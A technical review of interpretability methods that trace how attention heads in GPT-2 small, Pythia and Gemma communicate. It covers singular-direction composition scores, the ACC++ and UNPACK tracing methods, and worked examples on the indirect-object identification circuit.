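$$\text{CS}_j = \frac{\lVert R\,\sigma_j u_j b_j^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\sigma_j} = \frac{\lVert R\,u_j\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert_F}.$$

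The part's own strength cancels, so the score measures only how strongly the later head reads the direction $u_j$, relative to everything it reads. The score therefore uses only the later head's strengths, whereas the whole-head CS uses both heads' strengths and the Projection Kernel (PK) uses neither.

The whole head's score is an average of the scores of its parts:

$$\text{CS}^2 = \sum_j q_j\, \text{CS}_j^2,$$

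where $q_j$ is part $j$'s share of the earlier matrix's total squared strength. This is why a narrow channel disappears. When two heads in GPT-2 small have 64 equally strong directions each and share only one, the shared part scores 0.125 against a chance level of 0.036, but averaging brings the whole head's score down to 0.039.

Such a small rise would be undetectable in a trained model, where scores vary widely between pairs of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compared every pair of heads in GPT-2 small with random rotations of the same matrices. For query composition, 61% of pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance, and 27% scored at least two below it. Comparing the 64 parts of one head with each other removes some of this variation, because the later head is the same for all of them.

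Merullo and colleagues number the parts from zero, starting with the strongest, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of inhibition head 8.6. Its score with the queries of name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the 64 parts of 8.6, whereas the largest of 64 normally distributed values would typically be a little over two above. The other inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, also have one dominant part each.

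The value link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads uses two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. Yamagiwa and colleagues' PK diagram lacked links of this kind. To find out what the two directions carry, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates. Activity along the two directions separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well.

### Removing and rescaling the channel

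To test whether the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output weights from the remaining parts, and ran the model on IOI prompts. They measured the inhibition score, which is 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score averages about 0.7 in the unedited model.

Removing the best-scoring part of any one of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%. This is a substantial effect for one direction out of 64 in one head, with the three other inhibition heads intact. Removing the best-scoring part of head 7.3 had little effect, although that part also stands out in the weights.

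In a more drastic edit, Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-scoring part of each inhibition head, four of the 256 directions in total. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, nearly half its original value. When they instead kept the strongest part of each head, it fell to 0.04. So the directions these heads write most strongly are not the ones that matter most here, which is a good reason to leave the earlier head's strengths out of the weight-based score.

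They also tested what information a direction carries by replacing the whole output of 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that 8.10.1 writes. They used 100 prompts in which "Mary" comes first and 100 in which "John" does. Changing the multiple one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The replacement was the same for every prompt, so it could not contain information about the names. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect.

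The formula for an attention score shows how a single number can select a name. If an inhibition head writes $\alpha u$ at the final position, its direct contribution to the difference between the two names' scores is

$$\alpha\, u^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{first}} - x_{\text{second}}),$$

where $x_{\text{first}}$ and $x_{\text{second}}$ are the streams at the first and second names. For the sign of $\alpha$ to pick a position on every prompt, these two streams have to differ in a consistent way along the direction that $u$ is matched with. The information about which name came first must therefore already be at the names' own positions, and the inhibition head only has to supply a sign.

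This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the position signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal, but it leaves the name signal unexplained, since one number could hardly identify one name out of a hundred. The name signal may travel along other directions.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that experiments on subspaces can create an illusion, because the change may affect the output in a way the model doesn't normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues swapped the activity in the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and made the model switch to the other name 35% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had reached 111.5% and 45.1% with a direction optimised for the purpose, while their baseline scored −8% and 0%.

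These effects are large for directions chosen from the weights, but a large effect does not rule out an illusion. The deletions are better evidence against one because they only remove something the head was already writing, which makes it harder to attribute the result to an artificial signal.

### Choosing from longer lists

If the inhibition heads help select a name by its position, they may do the same for lists of more than two items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a synthetic task they call Laundry List. Each prompt lists some objects to buy, then mentions all but one of them again in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. If the list is a pencil, a cup and a ball, and the second sentence mentions the ball and the pencil, the answer is "cup". They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

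GPT-2 small answers 64% of the three-object prompts correctly and does worse as the lists grow. It is strongly biased towards the last object. The inhibition heads are highly active on these prompts and attend to the objects that occur twice.

Rescaling a single inhibition direction could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or the last object. Merullo and colleagues then varied three directions together, those of 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1. They tried 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object 9.9 attended to most. With short lists, the three-dimensional space divides neatly into regions, one for each position in the list. Each additional object adds a wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become small and start to break up.

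They next set the values along the three directions to a region that matched the position of the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the inhibition channel is part of a general mechanism for indexing items in a text, and that crowding in this small space helps explain why the model fails on long lists.

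The intervention gives the model the position of the right answer, so the model could not have reached the higher accuracy by itself. The result does show that 9.9 can use the channel to choose among more than two objects. The evidence for crowding is weaker. With three objects, each region has plenty of room, yet the unedited model gets a third of the answers wrong, and supplying the right signal corrects many of them. Much of the error on short lists must therefore come from a wrong signal rather than a lack of space. Larger models in the OPT and Pythia families also do worse on longer lists, although their accuracy falls more slowly. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether those models use the same mechanism.

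### How much of the circuit the weights reveal

Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the IOI circuit without running the model. They started from part 7.9.6 and scored earlier heads on how well their outputs match what this part reads, and later heads on how well they read what it writes. In charts of these scores, the heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit stand out more clearly than when the whole matrix of 7.9 is used.

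This recovery is partial, and it relied on earlier results. Path patching had already identified 7.9 as an inhibition head and 9.9 as a name mover, and the scores between those two heads had singled out part 6. Without these results, someone would have to search 9,504 pairs of heads with 64 parts each, or 608,256 scores for each route, and many of the high scores would probably belong to other behaviours. Merullo and colleagues also judged the result by eye, circling the heads already known to be in the circuit, and did not report how many other heads scored as high.

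Some of the findings also hold in Pythia-160m. Using path patching on IOI prompts, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5. A single part, 6.6.2, again dominates the inhibition signal, and an induction head composes strongly with it through values. Pythia's developers released versions of the model from throughout training, so Merullo and colleagues could take this part from the fully trained model and add it to head 6.6 in earlier versions. Adding the part strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. They note, however, that Pythia's rotary position embeddings prevent a clean calculation of query and key scores.

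### No single direction for induction

The method did not work for key composition. None of the parts of previous-token head 4.11 stood out against the keys of induction head 5.5.

A wide channel would explain this. In Song and colleagues' experiment, for example, a shared subspace of 50 directions preserved most of GPT-2's copying. If two heads with 64 equally strong directions share 50 of them, each of those 50 parts scores 0.125, the same as the single shared part in the narrow example. But now most of the head's parts have that score, so none is far above the average. The whole head scores 0.111, about three times the chance level.

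Whole-matrix scores should therefore be better at finding this pair, and they are. In Wang's 2026 map, for each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, including 5.5, the earlier head with the highest key-composition score is 4.11. Splitting a matrix helps find a narrow channel but can hide a wide one, so a researcher who does not know the width in advance needs both scores.

The decomposition could also miss a narrow channel if the information travels along a mixture of several singular directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, note that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', relied on singular directions aligning with features without explaining why they would. They trained a toy model with visible feature directions, together with an attention head that had to attend when one feature was present at the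 destination and another at the source. The strongest singular directions of the head's QK matrix came to match those two features.

They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair of features if the features as a whole are spread evenly over the space. In a larger simulation, a head that had to respond to 20 pairs, each with a different importance, aligned with all of them.

These results make the method more credible, but they concern the QK matrix, so they do not fully cover Merullo and colleagues' decomposition of the inhibition heads' OV matrices. The method also depends on the directions differing in importance. When several singular values are equal, the decomposition is not unique, because any rotation of the corresponding directions is equally valid. If a head passes on thousands of token identities with similar strength, any one of them is unlikely to have its own singular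 direction.

### Head 8.3: a strong match with little effect

The highest scores with 9.9 come from heads other than the inhibition heads. When Merullo and colleagues scored the parts of every head before layer 9 against 9.9's queries, they found high-scoring parts in heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, which previous studies had not linked to copying. The highest score belonged to 8.3.0, but removing this part changed the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01.

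Ranking the parts by weight puts 8.3.0 first, which is a clear false positive if the ranking is meant to predict which part matters most in the IOI task. But the weight score measures whether 9.9 reads what 8.3.0 writes, and there is some evidence that it does. Rescaling 8.3.0 on IOI prompts changed the inhibition score, although 8.3.0 did not select a name by position as the inhibition directions do.

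Merullo and colleagues looked for a different function. Head 8.3 does not copy names: it scores 0% on a copying test on which head 9.9 scores 100%. On web text, it often attends to a word that could plausibly come next. They tested this with pairs of short texts, such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and the same text ending in "drinking". Over 84 pairs, the head gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to nouns that did not.

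This suggests that 8.3 might direct 9.9 towards relevant words. To test this, Merullo and colleagues took web text on which 8.3 was highly active and added the direction that 8.3.0 writes, multiplied by −1,000, to the stream. The attention of 9.9 to the word that 8.3 attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. They point out that the two heads may need to attend to different tokens of the same phrase. In "the corridor", 8.3 attends to "corridor", but 9.9 would have to start with "the" to copy the phrase.

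An idle channel therefore seems more likely than an accidental match, but the evidence is weak. A large artificial signal moves attention by three percentage points, but this does not show that 8.3 normally sends such a signal. The missing test is to delete 8.3.0 on the text where 8.3 is active and measure whether 9.9 attends less to the relevant words. Merullo and colleagues report this deletion only for IOI.

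Even on IOI, the channel may be active. The inhibition score is a difference between 9.9's attention to two names, so if 8.3.0 raised or lowered both by the same amount, removing it would leave the score unchanged. The logit difference in Wang and colleagues' path patching would likewise miss an equal change in both names' logits. Measuring 9.9's total attention to the names would help to distinguish a channel that carries nothing from one that carries something irrelevant to the choice between them.

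### Several functions in one head

The same distinction appears in work by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, who split every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small into singular directions and used prompts to learn which ones a task needs. They gave each direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its strength, and trained the masks to minimise

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

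The first term measures how much the masked model's predictions $p_m$ differ from the original predictions $p$. The second term penalises every direction that remains. For the OV and MLP matrices, activity from an altered prompt replaced whatever the masks removed.

On IOI, with about 9% of its directions kept, the model made the same prediction as the full model on 77% of prompts. Learning which directions to keep reproduced the full model's predictions much better than keeping the strongest ones or random ones. This supports Merullo and colleagues' finding that a direction's strength poorly predicts its relevance, using a method that did not start from known heads.

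Several of the remaining directions in the name movers' QK matrices seem to have different functions. In head 9.6, one responds to the start of the text, another gives names high scores and verbs low ones, and a third favours names, usually more on their first mention than their second. In head 9.9, direction 16 scores repeated mentions of a name 2.31 points lower, on average, than first mentions. The label "name mover" therefore covers several operations, and a whole-head CS averages over all of them, even when an earlier head affects only one.

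Some of these labels are less certain than others. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi suggest that direction 20 in head 10.0 favours the indirect object, but it does so in only 54 to 59% of cases. They also analysed each matrix separately, so they did not test, for example, whether the inhibition heads write into 9.9's direction 16. They acknowledge that each direction's causal role has not yet been established.

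Their results offer another possible explanation for 8.3.0. The strongest direction in 9.9's QK matrix gives high scores to the first token, the usual resting position. The CS of a part still depends on the later head's strengths, so a part that writes along this direction would score high regardless of how it affects the choice between names. Such a part could control how much 9.9 attends to the names at all. Nobody has reported testing this.

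A task on gendered pronouns gives a clearer example of a strong direction that is not needed. The model has to complete sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". The strongest OV direction of head 11.7 promotes words such as "her" and "herself", and its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender-related direction listed in the study. But the direction was about equally active in masculine and feminine contexts (0.755 and 0.774 on average), so it did not help to distinguish them, and its learned mask was almost zero.

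The mask for a direction in head 10.9 stayed at 1. This direction promotes similar words, but its activity averaged −0.273 in masculine contexts and 0.652 in feminine ones. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi tested whether directions like this control the pronoun by setting their activity to its average in contexts of the opposite gender. The model changed 83.5% of its "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". When they also doubled the directions' strengths, the figures rose to 100% and 67%.

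A direction can have a function even if its mask is near zero, because the penalty pushes the mask toward zero for any direction whose work another can do. Redundant heads create the same difficulty. On a task about comparing years, direction 26 of head 9.1 gave its highest score to the relevant year on 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was almost zero. Two other directions in the same head picked out that year on at least 99.8% of prompts and kept masks of 1.

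The masks also select one set of singular directions for a whole task. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant directions depend on the input, so they choose them separately for each prompt.

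## Tracing one prompt at a time with directions taken from the weights

Franco and Crovella object that the Composition Score is static, whereas the singular directions a head relies on change with the input. Merullo and colleagues mostly picked one or two directions by hand for each pair of heads. Franco and Crovella also take their directions from a head's QK matrix, but they first run the model on a prompt, then select the directions that produced the head's attention on that prompt.

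### How few directions make up a score

An attention score in GPT-2 small can be written as a sum of 64 terms, $\sigma_k (u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$, one for each singular direction of the QK matrix. Even the term with the largest $\sigma_k$ is zero when the destination's residual stream $x_d$ is perpendicular to $u_k$ or the source's residual stream $x_s$ is perpendicular to $v_k$. On an IOI prompt in Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. This is a problem for any static score that gives more weight to directions with larger singular values.

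Franco and Crovella separate the terms that matter from the rest by treating as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If a score of 7 consists of the terms 5, 3, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, the last three add up to −1 and count as noise, which leaves 5 and 3 as the signal. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually has 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. This was true on ordinary web text as well as on IOI prompts.

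They applied this rule to 256 IOI prompts, looking only at cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token and ignoring attention to the first token. Inhibition head 8.6 kept using the same six or so directions. Name mover 9.9 used a larger set, though some appeared often. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole token identities. When the heads were not attending strongly to a token, they used different directions.

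Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one direction in its QK matrix, since finding the preceding position takes very little information. Its connection to the induction heads seems to use many directions, because the OV matrix has to pass on the identity of the token at that position.

### Finding the heads that wrote the signal

After finding the signal directions for a token pair, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along them. When they used all 64 directions of name movers 9.9 and 10.0, many earlier heads scored high at the final token, and the known links were not apparent. When they used only the signal directions, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

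They then traced the circuit backwards from the three name movers. At each step, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contributions, then repeated this for each of those heads that was attending strongly to one token. Of the heads on the most frequent connections, 52% belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit.

Some of the extra heads may be errors, but others may be parts of the computation that the earlier study missed. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. The trace also includes heads that write information at the position of "Mary", which the name movers use to attend to that position. Wang and colleagues had not identified where this information came from.

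### A linear substitute for softmax

Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this approach into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. According to their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, ACC takes a head that attends from one token to another and finds the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing in that subspace.

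Softmax makes this difficult because the attention on one token depends on the scores of all the others. The 2025 method replaces the attention weight with a linear quantity, relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of its competitors:

$$\text{relative}(d,s) = \text{score}(d,s) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq s} \text{score}(d,j),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. If a token receives more than an equal share of the attention, $1/n$, its relative attention is positive. The reverse does not hold. With scores of 2, 5 and −5, the first token's relative attention is 2, but it receives less than 5% of the attention because the second token's score is so much higher.

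ACC selects the fewest singular directions that account for all of a token's relative attention, and then the fewest components that do. This can be more than is needed to explain why the head attended there. Suppose a head can attend to 16 tokens, and one scores 4.1 higher than the other 15, which are tied. It receives 80% of the attention. If its lead is the sum of contributions of 3.2, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, all three positive ones are needed to account for the whole lead. But removing the 3.2 alone would lower the attention to 14%.

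### ACC++ step by step

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the true attention weight. Its version, ACC++, needs one run of the model per prompt and no counterfactual prompt.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with high attention between them. Decide whether to look for signals at the destination, which affect the query, or at the sources, which affect the keys.
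2. List the candidates. Each is one earlier component's output along one singular direction of the head's QK matrix. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500.
3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token the head could attend to.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen attention weight.
5. Remove the highest-ranked candidate and recalculate the attention. Continue down the ranking until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain this attention.
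6. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals.

The trace starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. On the source side, removing a candidate component means removing what it wrote along the direction taken from the weights at every source token, because a signal that helps all source tokens equally gives none an advantage.

The ranking in step 4 uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. It scales all the scores up together from zero, where attention is uniform, to their actual values, and adds up each candidate's effect along the way:

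$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt .$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their actual size. The bracket is the difference between what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score and the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores. In the constructed example with two source positions, the earlier head gets 0.498 on prompt A, where it adds 6 to one score, and zero on prompt B, where it adds 6 to both. The values for all the candidates sum to the difference between the actual attention on the chosen token and an equal share.

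Removing candidates cumulatively also finds redundant signals. Suppose two components each add 6 to the score of one of 16 tokens, and nothing else affects the scores. That token receives 99.99% of the attention, and removing either component leaves it with 96%. Removing one component at a time would therefore show almost no effect, whereas ACC++ removes both and lists both. The list may not be the shortest possible, because the ranking stays fixed during removal.

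The threshold is a constant divided by the number of available tokens. Franco and colleagues use 2.5 for IOI, so with 16 tokens the attention has to fall below about 16%. They chose the constant by plotting attention weights and finding where nearly uniform attention gives way to concentrated attention, which was between 1.5 and 2.5. A lower constant produces larger graphs, so the size of a traced circuit partly depends on this choice.

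ACC++ also handles biases and rotary position embeddings more simply than the 2025 version, which added an extra coordinate for biases and needed a different matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ instead replaces the stream at the destination with

$$\tilde{x}_d = W_Q^{+} R_d\,(W_Q x_d + b_Q),$$

where $b_Q$ is the query bias, $R_d$ is the rotation for position $d$, and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, which satisfies $W_Q W_Q^{+} = I$. Multiplying $\tilde{x}_d$ by $W_Q$ gives exactly the query the model uses. The same step works for keys, so each head needs only one decomposition. The identity requires $W_Q$ to have full rank, and the calculation is unreliable if the matrix comes close to losing it. Franco and colleagues checked this for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and found no problem.

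### Smaller graphs with similar accuracy

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to repeat the 2025 experiments on three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and choosing gendered pronouns. Most signals now used only one singular direction, and the traced graphs had fewer components and connections on average. Tracing a prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for the two small models and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma.

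The smaller graphs matched the first published circuit for each task about as well as the 2025 graphs did, and were also consistent with the results of three patching-based methods. This is useful evidence that ACC++ finds the right components in general. But researchers obtained the published circuits by averaging over many prompts, so agreement with them cannot confirm the details ACC++ reports for a single prompt.

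Franco and colleagues also tested whether the signals have meanings people can describe. For each signal, they searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs on which it was most active. One language model wrote a short description from the top 40 examples, and another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the top examples than for the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

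The standard is fairly low because Franco and colleagues intended it only to separate signals from noise. A description could pass if the judge accepted it for 17 of the 20 top examples and 8 of the 20 random ones. The judge's median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The search also favours signals that directly support attending to a token, so it may give poor descriptions of signals that work by suppressing competing tokens.

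### The same heads carry different signals

To find out how much circuits vary within one task, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced every prompt that a model answered correctly and compared the circuits by the share of parts they had in common.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, and name order hardly mattered. Gemma's circuits grouped only weakly by either name order or wording. The groups were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the singular directions on each connection, and less clear when they compared only the connections or only the components. Two prompts can therefore use the same connection between two heads but different directions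 within it, and a single score for that pair of heads cannot represent the difference.

Franco and colleagues picked a representative circuit for each name order in GPT-2 small and compared the signals that each head received. Induction head 5.9 received nearly identical signals in both circuits. Name mover 9.9 had the same role in both, but the signals it received at the final token pointed in partly opposite directions.

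One of the two prompts was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. When the correct name comes first in the pair, the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as a token that completes a sequence.

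Merullo and colleagues' experiments with the sign of an inhibition direction implied that something already marks the names by position, and the trace suggests which heads do so. However, the signals at the names had a similarity close to zero between the two name orders, rather than pointing in opposite directions, so switching the order does not simply reverse every signal.

A small change in wording can also give a head an additional role. Two of the Pythia prompts differ mainly in whether the people are "working at" a place or "commuting to" it. In the circuit for the "commuting to" prompt, which contains an extra "to", head 4.5 also acts at the final "to". Franco and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model distinguish this "to", which introduces the recipient, from the earlier one.

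Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in circuits from automated methods may therefore be real variation between prompts.

### Four languages

Franco and colleagues then translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, giving 800 prompts including the English ones. They traced these prompts in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. Both models used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages. But when the comparison included singular directions, Gemma's circuits grouped by language. The signals therefore suggest that Gemma uses partly language-specific information to do the task, which a list of the heads involved would not show.

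In Gemma, the circuits of two languages also differed more when the languages were less closely related or had less similar syntax. This is weak evidence of a general relationship, because four languages give only six pairs and three of the four are Romance. Any measure that separates English from the other three would produce a similar correlation.

### Do singular directions match features?

ACC++ looks for signals along singular directions, so its results are easiest to interpret if each direction corresponds to a feature, something the model represents consistently. Franco and colleagues proved in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that singular directions can match features exactly, but their result requires the model's features to be spread evenly over the stream.

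A more general result in the same paper covers uneven features. If the head should respond to a feature $x$ at the destination, training produces the singular direction

$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1} x, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over all the features that can appear there. The direction turns away from crowded parts of the stream, because the head has to detect $x$ without responding to other features. For example, take two dimensions where $\Sigma$ is four times as large along one axis as along the other, and let $x$ lie midway between them. The cosine between $x$ and the direction the head reads is then 0.86.

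This also affects comparisons of weights. An earlier head could write exactly the feature that a later head reads, yet the two directions would not fully match. A score computed from the weights alone would then understate how strongly the heads interact.

Real models are far from the even case. Franco and colleagues' guarantee of approximate alignment requires their measure of unevenness to be below 0.5, but they estimated values between 10 and 55 in different layers of GPT-2, so the guarantee does not apply. In a toy model with similarly uneven features, the average cosine between features and singular directions still stayed above 0.75. That is much better than chance, but it allows an angle of about 41 degrees, so a direction could easily pick up other features too.

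Several features can match a head's singular directions only if the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, because singular directions always are. Training produced this arrangement in the toy model. The most important pair of features aligned first, and the next feature then became perpendicular to it. But the toy model has only one head, whereas a real model has many heads that read the same stream and may need different features to be perpendicular. Franco and colleagues leave open how models resolve this.

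Nobody can observe a real model's features directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular directions match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few directions should account for most of a head's relative attention. For the heads in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, one to four directions were typically enough by the end of training, though some heads did not show this concentration strongly. The concentration was much weaker early in training, and it disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping their strengths.

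The rotation test rules out a few large singular values as the cause of the effect. It doesn't establish that each direction has one meaning because, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, a singular direction could align with a direction that many features share. The low interpretability rate in Gemma is another reason for caution, although the automated descriptions may partly explain the low rate.

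The basic result of ACC++ does not depend on this assumption. If removing certain candidates lowers a head's attention below the threshold, those candidates explain the attention regardless of what their directions mean. Poor alignment would produce more signals and make them harder to describe.

### Causing attention and causing the answer

A signal that causes a head to attend to a token may have no effect on the answer. For example, heads usually attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move. The 2025 poster reports that low-dimensional "control signals" produce this attention, and that some of the singular directions involved are nearly identical across heads. These signals determine where the heads attend, but the heads then move little information.

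ACC++ also explains only where a head attends and does not trace the information the head receives from there, so its connections represent query and key composition. In the IOI circuit, the inhibition heads get the information about which name was repeated mainly through their values. ACC++ can explain why head 8.6 attends to the second "John", but it does not trace a signal that the head receives there through its values. Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram also lacked these value links, so the two methods can miss the same step for different reasons.

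Franco and Crovella tested whether signals affect the answer by changing them and letting the model finish its computation. In the 2024 study, they removed or doubled the signal on individual connections. Removal lowered the logit difference for almost every connection they tested, and doubling generally raised it. These changes typically altered the length of the stream's vector by less than 1%. With ACC++, removing or strengthening signals again changed performance on IOI substantially in the three models, while the same changes along random directions had much weaker effects.

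The result also depends on where one removes the signal. Heads 0.9 and 0.11 send signals to many later heads. When they removed either head's signals from the stream right after the head wrote them, performance fell significantly, and removing both heads' signals lowered it further. Removing the same signals only from the inputs of the receiving heads in the traced graph had a smaller effect. Franco and Crovella suggest that the model has redundant paths, so a signal can be necessary for one head's attention without being necessary for the answer.

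A trace can leave a head's total effect on the output unclear, as in a translation example from Gemma-2 2B. After an English sentence ending in "a book and a card", the model completes the French "un livre et une" with "carte" with a probability of 99%. Without the English sentence, the probability is about 8%. In the trace, two heads, 18.6 and 19.1, attend from "une" to "card" and together supply 19% of the contributions listed for "carte". MLP layers supply most of the rest. These layers may be responding to what the two heads wrote, in which case the heads' total effect is much larger than 19%, or they may be responding to the French text alone. ACC++ traces the causes of attention, so it does not distinguish these possibilities. Testing them would require removing the two heads' outputs and running the later layers again.

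## Dividing an attention score among the components and features behind it

ACC++ explains why a head attends to a token, but it does not trace what the head then moves or what the MLP layers do with it. UNPACK also follows these routes, and Chen and colleagues use it to recover the main links of the IOI circuit from one forward pass. UNPACK treats an MLP layer as a lookup, like attention. Each neuron's fixed input direction acts as a key, its fixed output direction acts as a value, and its activation is the weight.

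### UNPACK's interaction score

If $c_{k,s}$ is what component $k$ wrote at source position $s$, its part of the later head's score there is $x_d^{\top} W_{QK}\, c_{k,s}$, with the query held fixed. The interaction score is the standard deviation of these parts across the source positions:

$$\text{interaction}_k(d) = \operatorname{std}_s\big(x_d^{\top} W_{QK}\, c_{k,s}\big).$$

Suppose there are four source positions. A component that adds 6 to the attention score at every position gets an interaction score of 0, which is right because softmax ignores a uniform shift. A component that adds 6 at one position and nothing at the others gets 2.6. But a component that subtracts 6 at one position also gets 2.6, even if that position was already receiving almost no attention and the subtraction barely changed anything. The interaction score therefore measures how unevenly a component changes the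 attention scores, which is not quite the same as how much it changes the attention.

For MLP layers, UNPACK instead takes the square root of the sum of squares of a component's contributions to the neurons' inputs. Each neuron's activation depends only on its own input, so adding the same amount to every neuron's input can change the layer's output.

Chen and colleagues tested these scores by ablation in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They added up each component's scores over all later heads, or over all later MLP layers. They cut the component's route to those heads or layers and measured how much worse the model predicted 200 sentences of ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. It was as high in the largest model as in most of the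 smaller ones. Comparing components within a layer is stricter than pooling them all, because components in early layers have more later heads to affect and so tend to have larger totals.

This is good evidence that the scores track something the models use, but the test was fairly easy. Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer to span the range of scores, and components with widely spaced scores are easier to rank correctly than randomly chosen ones. The test also concerns a component's total influence on everything after it, so it does not show that the score for any one pair of heads is right. Because the score holds the query fixed, it covers only what components write at source positions. Measuring a link that runs through queries, such as the one from the inhibition heads to the name movers, requires the other part of the method.

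### Credit along the key, query and value branches

That other part works backwards from the answer. Each component starts with credit equal to what it added to the logit of the right answer, or to the logit difference on IOI. If the component is a head, UNPACK divides its credit among the source positions according to how much each supplied to the head's output. It then splits each position's credit into equal thirds for the keys, queries and values, and divides each third among the earlier components in proportion to these quantities:

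| Branch | Component $j$'s part | Where $j$ wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Key | $x_d^{\top} W_{QK}\, c_{j,s}$ | source $s$ |
| Query | $c_{j,d}^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$ | destination $d$ |
| Value | $(W_V c_{j,s}) \cdot (W_V x_s)$ | source $s$ |

Each of those components passes its credit back in the same way until it reaches the token embeddings. This gives a set of paths from input tokens to the answer, with a branch label at every head.

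A component's share is its part divided by the sum of all the parts, so shares can become large when positive and negative parts nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4, the sum is 1, so one unit of credit turns into 5 and −4, and the amounts can keep growing at every step back. Chen and colleagues therefore never let the denominator fall below 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example, that minimum is 7.2, and the shares become 0.69 and −0.56. When they left out this minimum, the tokens with the most credit mattered no more to the model's predictions than tokens picked at random.

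The equal thirds are chosen rather than measured, so UNPACK cannot show that a later head's queries mattered more than its keys. It can show which earlier head contributed most to those queries.

### Three IOI links, and the heads in layer 0

To study a single link between heads, Chen and colleagues start dividing the credit at the receiving head instead of at the answer. They did this on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, ranking earlier heads from layer 1 onwards. The table lists the median rank of the best-placed head in the sending role and how often any head in that role appeared.

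| Link | Query branch | Key branch | Value branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition to name mover | 1 (100%) | 10 (48%) | none found |
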